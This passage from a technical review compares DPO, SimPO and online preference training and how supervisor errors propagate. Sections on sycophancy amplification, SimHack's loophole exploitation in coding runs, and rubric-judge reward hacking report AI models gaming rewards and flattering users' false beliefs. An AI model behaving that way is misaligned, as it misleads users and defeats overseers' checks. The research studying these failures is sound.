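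Pairs with only one label can overshoot instead, because there is no 70% to fit.

Ferrara and colleagues give evidence of how uneven this is. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people. The labels favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. If formatting alone raised the log-odds of being preferred by 0.98, the optimal policy would use Markdown in about 79% of its answers even at a β of 1. Some formatted answers may have won because they were longer or better, so 0.98 probably overstates the bias.

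Even so, the implicit reward had acquired the formatting bias. It predicted held-out labels 6.6 percentage points more accurately when the two answers differed in formatting than when they did not. Counting how often a trait appears in the policy's output can therefore miss a bias that training has begun to introduce.

Ferrara and colleagues propose BA-DPO, which adds a bias term to the DPO loss for each trait that developers name in advance. This term can absorb the labellers' preference for the trait, so that the policy doesn't have to learn it. The method cannot correct biases that developers haven't named. In a test with planted biases, DPO raised the probability that the model signed its answers with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the added length.

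### When training amplifies sycophancy

A real prompt allows many flattering answers and many correct ones, and their scores vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes flattering answers more common overall. It defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief the user has stated or implied.

For one such prompt, let *p* be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over those answers, and *m*₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β there means more pressure.) The optimal policy agrees with the user at a rate of

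$$\frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

This is higher than *p* exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. When β is large and training pressure is weak, this means sycophancy rises if the reward model scores agreement higher on average.

Under stronger pressure (a lower β), a few answers with very high scores can determine which kind of answer training favors. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and at a β of 2 training raises its share from 50% to 55%. At a β of 1 the share falls to 48%, and at 0.1 it is practically zero, because the corrections that score 3 dominate. If the rare high scores belonged to agreeing answers, stronger pressure would favor agreement instead.

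Shapira and colleagues also argue that the effect almost disappears when the reference policy is confident of the facts, because the change in the rate contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*). Whether it does depends on the weights. In the earlier example, the reference policy agreed only 1% of the time, and a factor of 4,800 raised that to 98%.

The paper traces the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. It uses the log-odds that the supervisor prefers the agreeing answer, averaged across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the model doesn't fit, the average guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only when it exceeds an error term.

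Training can reduce sycophancy even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the tenth wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.16, so weak training pressure would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief.

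Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

This penalty gives the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. In the two-answer example, the penalty is 0.85, which exactly cancels the supervisor's bias. However, it only restores the reference policy's rate of sycophancy, so any sycophancy already present in that policy remains. Training also needs a detector that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper does not test the correction, though it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

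Shapira and colleagues tested the condition for amplification on factual questions, to which they added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Some of the gap could reflect style, because the different instructions may also have changed the answers' tone or length.

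The next test used best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but this comparison covers only one public pair of models.

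The theory covers the exact optimum of KL-penalised RLHF, which PPO approximates, and best-of-N sampling. The paper doesn't discuss DPO or SimPO. Its condition should also apply to DPO when DPO reaches the same optimum, but not to SimPO, whose optimum doesn't depend on the reference policy.

### Errors that sampling finds

The labels may contain almost no information about a flaw that the scorer would reward. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers has such a flaw. A dataset of 10,000 pairs, about the size of MultiPref, contains 20,000 answers, so the flaw would appear about twice on average and has a 14% chance of not appearing at all. An online run that samples a million answers would produce it about 100 times even if training never changed its frequency.

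Training increases the flaw's rate, because each overrated answer makes similar ones more likely. If the rate doubled with every 100,000 samples, the flaw would appear about 10,000 times in the million samples, and in 5% of the last 100,000. These numbers are also illustrative, and a million samples is a large run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs that averaged about 59,000 answers each. The flaw would appear about six times in a run that size if training did not reinforce it.

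Those runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding problems whose automatic checks had loopholes. Deng and colleagues recorded the onset of exploitation, the first step at which at least half the sampled answers used a loophole. A higher starting rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. Sampling more answers per problem and ordering the problems from easy to hard each made the onset earlier.

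They also built a simulator that tracks only the chances of a correct answer, an exploit or another failure on each problem, and updates them after every sampled batch. When fitted to runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%. Sampling and reinforcement therefore explain much of the timing in this setting, although a program scored the answers rather than a person or a reward model.

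The average reward may not reveal a supervisor's errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the average reward from a pass-or-fail check depends only on how many answers pass. If 40% of answers are correct and 5% are wrong but accepted, the average reward is 0.45. If training lowers the correct share to 35% and raises the wrongly accepted share to 25%, the average reward rises to 0.60 even though the model has become worse.

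A model seems to find a judge's bias more easily when the feature the judge favours tends to accompany good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the onset of reward hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478, depending on which bias was planted in the judge. It came later when the favoured feature had little connection with task success early in training.

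A KL penalty restrains this search, but how well it works depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if such errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model. For example, suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than *t* is 1/*t*². Answers overrated by more than a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.002. If the chance were *e*^−*t* instead, the same increase in probability, from 10⁻¹² to one in 10,000, for the most overrated answers would add only about 0.003.

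The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, and clipping the scores removes heavy tails. Ordinary errors can still do harm because the flattering answer needed an advantage of only 0.85.

Making an earlier offline stage more conservative may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models given more conservative DPO training showed more reward hacking in the online training that followed.

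Online training makes the result depend more on how the scorer rates unfamiliar answers. This can help or hurt, since sampling also gives the scorer a chance to correct bad answers.

### Weight on answers that nobody compared

DPO and SimPO can also raise the probability of an answer that no supervisor has approved. Xu, Fu and colleagues' theorem describes an extreme case, in which the reference policy never generates the answer. This can happen without any mistake by the supervisor, but a single wrong label on a rare answer can have a similar effect.

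Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a problem with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. The data cover the best answer well but contain only one comparison with a poor answer. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the poor answer wins by chance 27% of the time even if its true reward is a full point lower. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO, IPO and SimPO all learn a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable. This holds for any β and any SimPO margin, and it doesn't require a large KL divergence. A good but rare answer can also lose by chance, in which case training worsens a policy that was already the best available.

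The proof doesn't cover PPO, but a reward model trained on the same lone label could overrate the poor answer too.

### Errors carried between rounds

Iterative DPO usually takes the latest policy as the reference for the next round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that any bias the policy has learned from noisy labels then becomes part of that round's objective.

At a β of 1, each round's optimum multiplies the flattering answer's odds by about 2.3 relative to that round's reference policy. If the reference is updated after every round, the factor compounds to about 4,800 after ten rounds, the same as for one round at a β of 0.1. If every round keeps the original reference policy, the factor stays at about 2.3. Updating the reference therefore removes the limit that β places on total drift. SimPO has no reference policy, so its optimum for a given pair is the same in every round, although new rounds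 would still bring new answers.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar pattern. They gave a small Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran repeated rounds of DPO in which the latest model's answers always counted as better than the original model's. The trait often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the last checkpoint and used it as the reference. It mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. Real supervisors don't always prefer the newest model's answers, so this setup is closer to a worst case.

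Using the highest-scoring of several samples as the chosen answer adds errors of its own. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that the scorer accepts more wrong answers as the number of samples grows. If a model cannot solve a problem and the scorer accepts 1% of wrong solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one is 8% with eight samples and 47% with 64.

Repeated rounds of training may remove a flaw in the starting model but keep a bias that the supervisor introduces in every round. This would reconcile two theoretical results that seem to disagree. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that retraining on preferred samples converges on the outputs with the highest reward, where "reward" means whatever the people choosing the samples prefer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that when a model learns from its own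 judgments, the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds.

### Predictions that experiments can test

If the supervisor's mistakes are already common in the labels, PPO and DPO should learn them to a similar degree when training has moved both policies equally far. More labels from the same supervisor should not help. If a flaw is rare in the stored pairs but the scorer rewards it, PPO and online DPO should exploit it more than offline DPO does, and sooner if they draw more samples. Adding many examples of the flaw to the stored pairs, with the supervisor's mistaken labels, should narrow this difference.

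The supervisor's ratings of the finished model can help distinguish the routes. If the model has learned to exploit the supervisor, the model's ratings rise while its true quality falls. If offline training has moved probability to bad answers that nobody compared, the supervisor should often rate those answers poorly too, so ratings and quality would fall together. Labelling new answers should repair the second problem but could make the first worse.

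The test for iterative DPO is to vary only the reference policy while keeping the supervisor and β fixed. A shared bias should keep growing if each round replaces the reference, but level off if every round uses the original reference.

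## Benchmark comparisons of DPO, SimPO and online training

Researchers train copies of one starting model with different methods and compare the results on standard tests. Most published comparisons don't test for supervisor exploitation. Since 2024, online training has mostly outperformed offline DPO in these comparisons, by margins ranging from under one point to about 30 points. Results for SimPO conflict, and almost none of the comparisons test it against PPO.

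### Dialogue, safety and code in 2024

Xu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about which policies PPO and DPO can find, also compared the two methods experimentally. They wanted to know why, at the time, DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks while ChatGPT relied on PPO. They used Llama 2 7B and versions of Code Llama with up to 34 billion parameters. These models are now old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

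For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic conversations that the original DPO paper had used. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 100 prompts, and four people judged each pair in a separate evaluation:

| Comparison and judge | PPO preferred | Tie | Other method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO, GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO and DPO, people | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and iterative DPO, GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
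| PPO and iterative DPO, people | 38 | 29 | 33 |

PPO is ahead in every row, but the sample is small. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. GPT-4 and the human judges also agreed on only about 60% of comparisons. A reward model not used in training separated the methods more clearly, with average scores of 0.53 for the starting model, 0.61 for DPO, 0.68 for iterative DPO and 0.72 for PPO. But PPO and iterative DPO were both trained against a learned reward model, which may have favored some of the same kinds of responses as the model used for scoring.

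The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on a general set of instructions. Helpfulness is relative to a model that the dataset's creators had released:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
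| None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers before preference training raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and PPO's by 0.1. DPO also gained more than PPO with Code Llama 13B on APPS, a set of programming problems, where fine-tuning on the task beforehand raised DPO's average from 0.24% to 12.8% and PPO's from 13.8% to 15.1%. This fits the theory, since DPO learns from stored answers that may be improbable under the model, while PPO learns from answers the model generates.

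PPO's helpfulness fell from 1.69 to −8.04 when the team removed all pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers from the data. The reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy often refused to answer.

For code, PPO used the problems' test cases for its reward instead of a learned reward model. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Code Llama 34B wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them after trying them on the public tests. It solved 15.2% of the problems before this training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO, after which it wrote only meaningless fragments.

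A score of zero shows that the training run broke the model, but it is little evidence of what DPO could achieve with other data or settings. The team varied DPO's batch size but kept the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁶, and the CodeContests pairs were programs from the dataset, not the model's own. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO raised the 34B model's success rate from 38.6% to 44.4%, but the 7B model's rate went from 30.0% to 29.4%.

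PPO itself needed a good deal of work. Xu and colleagues began with a basic version and added three changes in turn:

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
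| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common average and spread, so that one unusual batch can't cause an outsized update. A moving reference policy slowly follows the policy being trained, so the KL penalty restricts that policy less over a long run. On code, PPO either improved the model or halved its score, depending on these choices. On dialogue they made little difference, and even basic PPO scored higher than iterative DPO. Poor tuning can therefore explain some of PPO's earlier bad results on hard tasks, but this study tuned DPO much less than PPO.

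### How much the algorithm matters next to the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, asked how much of a model's improvement comes from the algorithm and how much from everything else. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Changing one ingredient at a time gave these averages:

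| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled conversations | 57.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

Better data added 3.2 points, PPO added 1.2 and the larger reward model added 0.6, while the extra prompts lowered the score by 0.4 points. These effects depend on the datasets chosen. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Training on the worst datasets left the model with a lower score than it started with.

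Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five of these datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The average gain was 0.7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences were larger on some skills. PPO-trained models scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. They also wrote out their steps more often on mathematics problems, which the researchers suggest may explain the gain in reasoning.

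PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points on safety, but this came entirely from the models trained on Chatbot Arena votes, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other.

Improving the reward model did little to improve the policy trained with PPO. When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model, increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points. When it was used for PPO, the larger size added only 0.6 points, mostly from GSM8K. Training the 13B reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained against it got slightly worse.

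PPO can use prompts for which nobody has written or compared answers. The policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62% when PPO used GSM8K's training questions as prompts and a 70B reward model. DPO would have needed new preference pairs for those questions.

PPO also beat DPO on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a 70B reward model. The paper's discussion puts DPO ahead there, but its scores show the reverse. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert, who worked on the study, described its PPO models as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, far more than its overall lead, so a study that reported only this benchmark would have overstated PPO's advantage.

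### Fresh answers with the same scorer

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO trained on answers that other models had written, while PPO trained on the policy's own answers, scored by a reward model. PPO's small lead could have come from any of these differences. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these factors better. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, always on the model's own answers and with the same scorer, and changed only how often they updated the weights of the model generating the answers. They also trained it with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value model.

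For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. Each DPO pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, so the team skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong. For instruction following, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A public reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair.

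| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on mathematics, 30 on AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4 Turbo) and 12 on Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). Both versions used the same reward model, so access to one can't explain the difference.

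The size of the gap may be partly due to the amount of data. The instruction-following runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes through the 1,000 prompts. Offline DPO reused the starting model's answers on each pass, while online DPO trained on new ones. More offline pairs might have narrowed the gap. The team had about 260,000 mathematics problems, so repetition was much less of an issue there, and the gap was also far smaller.

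Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well overall. Online DPO was slightly ahead on mathematics and clearly ahead on AlpacaEval 2, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard. The advantage of online training therefore does not seem to come from the policy gradient. On mathematics, refreshing the weights used to generate answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. Training at the same interval was too unstable for instruction following, where 32 updates already made up a full pass through the data.

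Online DPO on the WildChat prompts alone produced high chat scores but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided this loss, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 than chat training alone. Answers also grew longer during online chat training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Choosing checkpoints by their length-normalised reward limited this effect.

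All the results come from one starting model, and the reported errors mostly reflect variation across repeated samples from the finished models, not across repeated training runs. The study also used GRPO rather than PPO.

### Where SimPO stands

Meng and colleagues found SimPO ahead of DPO on chat benchmarks but compared it only with offline methods. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of models, contains a rare direct comparison with PPO. The team took an early version of their fine-tuned model, trained it on UltraFeedback with each method, and averaged its scores over their set of benchmarks:

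| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

PPO's worse run beat SimPO's better one by 1.6 points, but this is weak evidence because each method had only two runs, with no repeats. The six runs of length-normalised DPO differed by up to 10.5 points, and reducing the passes through the data from three to one was enough to raise the score from 53.4 to 57.3. More tuning could easily have changed SimPO's ranking. Still, both SimPO runs used settings close to those Meng and colleagues recommended, and both left the model worse than before training.

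*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later found a smaller deficit for SimPO. It took the Tülu 3 8B model from before its preference stage and trained it on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. The model's average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and to 62.4 with SimPO, for which four combinations of β and γ were tried. SimPO trailed DPO most on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 28.4 to DPO's 36.1, although it had led on that benchmark in all of its original settings.

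*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) searched a wide range of settings for each method. At their best settings, DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO scored almost the same. Averaged over all settings, SimPO and length-normalised DPO did better than ordinary DPO, so either was more likely to give a developer a good result with little tuning. SimPO moved further from the starting model than length-normalised DPO did.

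The largest comparison to include SimPO at several model sizes is by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* It comprises about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, trained on pairs that the models had generated from GSM8K's training problems. (Li describes an earlier benchmark by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, as larger, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but limited to one model size.) Accuracy on GSM8K's test problems was as follows:

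| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5B parameters and the best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but switching to LoRA at 3B made little difference to any method.

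Li's SimPO settings, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, are another reason for caution. To reach the margin, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token would have to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β, or 5, which would typically make its tokens about 150 times as probable. In *Tulu 3* the required gap was at most 0.5. At Li's settings, the weight on a pair is 0.62 when the two averages are equal and still 0.5 when the gap reaches 5, so it falls very slowly as training widens the gap. This may hurt small models more than large ones.

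The scoring rule also affects the results. GSM8K's strict rule accepts an answer only in the required format. Under a looser rule, SimPO loses its lead at 7B, scoring 81.0 to DPO's 85.0. The dip at 3B is also mostly due to format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7 under the strict rule and 62.9 under the looser one, and every method that Li checked with the looser rule scored below 62.9.

Li also compared 20 offline losses at 1.5B, including DPO and SimPO, with five runs each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The test was strict enough that ORPO's average lead of 4.1 points over DPO was not statistically significant. The result rules out large and reliable improvements over DPO in this setting, but the test could have missed a difference of two or three points.

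The methods differed little outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of the five main methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.5 points apart on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The gap was about as small on three tests of general reasoning.

The study is also limited to one model family and synthetic pairs, and none of the compared runs used PPO. A software bug gave repeated runs the same order of data, so the two runs per method at 7B were identical and count as one. Li fixed the bug and repeated the main offline runs at 1.5B and some at 3B, but not those at 7B, where the reversal appears.

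*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference methods, recommends SimPO as the default for most developers and describes it as consistently better than DPO. The results from *Tulu 3*, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and Li's smaller models don't support that description.

### Memory, compute and tuning

Several projects recorded how long each kind of training took:

| Project | DPO | Online training | Ratio |
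|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, 13B | 9 hours | PPO: 3 days, plus 10 hours for the reward model | about 9 |
| *Tulu 3* | 4 hours on one node | PPO: 28 hours on two nodes | 14 |
| Li, 1.5B | 0.33 GPU-hours | GRPO: 2.8 GPU-hours | about 8 |

The ratio for Ivison and colleagues compares only hours, because DPO may have run on fewer chips than PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the compute for PPO at four to eight times that for the offline methods, which is at or below the low end of these figures.

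Almost all the extra time goes into generating answers, which took more than 95% of the training time in the PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues. They cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. This is consistent with the benefit that Xu and colleagues found from large batches, because Ivison and colleagues still used 64 answers per update, so the policy had already changed by the time it reached the later answers in each batch.

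DPO with occasional refreshing is a compromise. Between refreshes, the generating model can write all its answers in parallel, without waiting for the training step. Lanchantin and colleagues did not report how much time this saved. Their runs used 32 GPUs for training and at least 8 more for generation, even with an 8-billion-parameter model.

SimPO saves little time or memory compared with DPO. In Li's runs, SimPO took 14 minutes and DPO 20 with a 1.5B model, and about 330 and 360 minutes with a 7B model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model (one or two bytes per parameter). But DPO saves the same memory if the reference log-probabilities are computed before training, and in *Tulu 3* this left the training losses nearly identical. PPO can't compute them in advance because it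 generates its responses during training.

Tuning multiplies the compute required, though its effect is harder to measure. Ivison and colleagues tried three values each of β and the learning rate for DPO. For PPO they tried four KL coefficients, several batch arrangements and up to three passes through the prompts, and more than one pass sometimes made training collapse. PPO also needs a good reward model, and RewardBench scores were poor predictors of which one would produce the best policy. The *Tulu 3* team trained its reward model once, without tuning it, and then did most of its preference training with DPO because each PPO experiment took so much more compute.

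Offline methods also need hyperparameter searches. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) tried six learning rates for SimPO on Llama 3 8B and five on Mistral 7B, with the highest Mistral rate 67 times the lowest. It chose 2 × 10⁻⁶ for both models. Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 model had become worse at mathematics when trained with SimPO at half that rate. In online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues often saw runs diverge suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting that limits how strongly it reacts to very small gradients.

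### Which differences replicate

Online training has outperformed offline DPO in different laboratories, with different models and on tasks from summarisation to mathematics, but not always. *Tulu 3* reports a later and more careful comparison in which PPO did slightly worse than DPO. Both methods used the same prompts, but the reward model was untuned. In Li's study, GRPO trailed DPO with a 0.5B model, which may have produced too few correct solutions to learn from, but led by 9 points with a 1.5B model.

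Online training's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points in Ivison and colleagues' study but 30 in Lanchantin and colleagues'. Most of Ivison and colleagues' offline datasets had about 60,000 pairs, with answers from a range of models, while Lanchantin and colleagues used one model's answers to 1,000 prompts. For online training, the latter also used a newer reward model and made many more passes. A developer with a large and varied set of pairs would probably see a gain from online training closer to 3.4 points.

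Fresh answers seem to matter more than the form of the loss. The best evidence comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, and the online DPO experiments on summarisation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* agree. The failure of iterative DPO on code appears to conflict with this, because Xu and colleagues also labelled the model's own programs with a nearly perfect scorer. The conflict may come from how they handled APPS problems that the model failed on every attempt. Lanchantin and colleagues left such problems out, but Xu and colleagues took the chosen answer from the dataset, which meant that many pairs compared someone else's program with the model's own. A model can learn to separate such pairs by style without getting better at solving the problem. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

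The effect of data quality also replicates. Ivison and colleagues found that changing the preference dataset changed DPO's average score by up to 9.5 points, while changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues found that filtering and prior fine-tuning changed DPO's safety rate by 40 points.

SimPO's lead over DPO has been less consistent. Which method scores higher depends on the dataset, the starting model, the settings and even the rule for marking answers, and the two performed about equally well after a thorough search of the settings. The four runs in *Tulu 3* favour PPO over SimPO but are too few to establish which is better. None of these studies applied SimPO's loss to fresh answers, so it is unknown whether online sampling would help SimPO as much as it helps DPO.

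## Experiments that measure over-optimisation with a simulated judge

To find out whether they should have stopped training a model earlier, developers would have to measure its true quality many times during the run, not only at the end. Collecting enough human judgments for that is expensive, so researchers use the scores of another AI model, the gold judge, as the measure of true quality. Training uses only a limited set of the gold judge's labels, or the scores of a proxy, a second model trained to imitate the gold judge. The researchers then plot the policy's gold-judge score against its KL divergence from the reference policy. If the curve rises and then falls, the policy has over-optimised.

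### The curve for PPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The gold judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao et al. trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then used PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty.

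If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the policy's gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7, and is back at its starting level by about 55. Larger proxies had a lower *b* and about the same *a*. Lowering *b* to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and a score of 1.79. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

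Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real on average, so true quality keeps rising with the proxy's score.

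A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. The policy stopped earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so its gold score at any given divergence was no higher. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

They also compared PPO with best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N peaked at a much smaller KL divergence, but PPO's peak was higher. The same KL divergence can therefore represent very different amounts of optimisation, so they advise against using it to compare methods. Comparing the height of each method's peak is safer.

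Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts that collecting new labels and training a new reward model during a run would raise the final gold score. Splitting the run into *k* equal parts, with a new reward model for each, should add *b d* log *k* to that score. In the first example above, using two parts would add 0.94 at the value of *d* where the one-part run peaked. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every part.

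### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy, but it can over-optimise too. In the 2024 paper that gave the null-space argument, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

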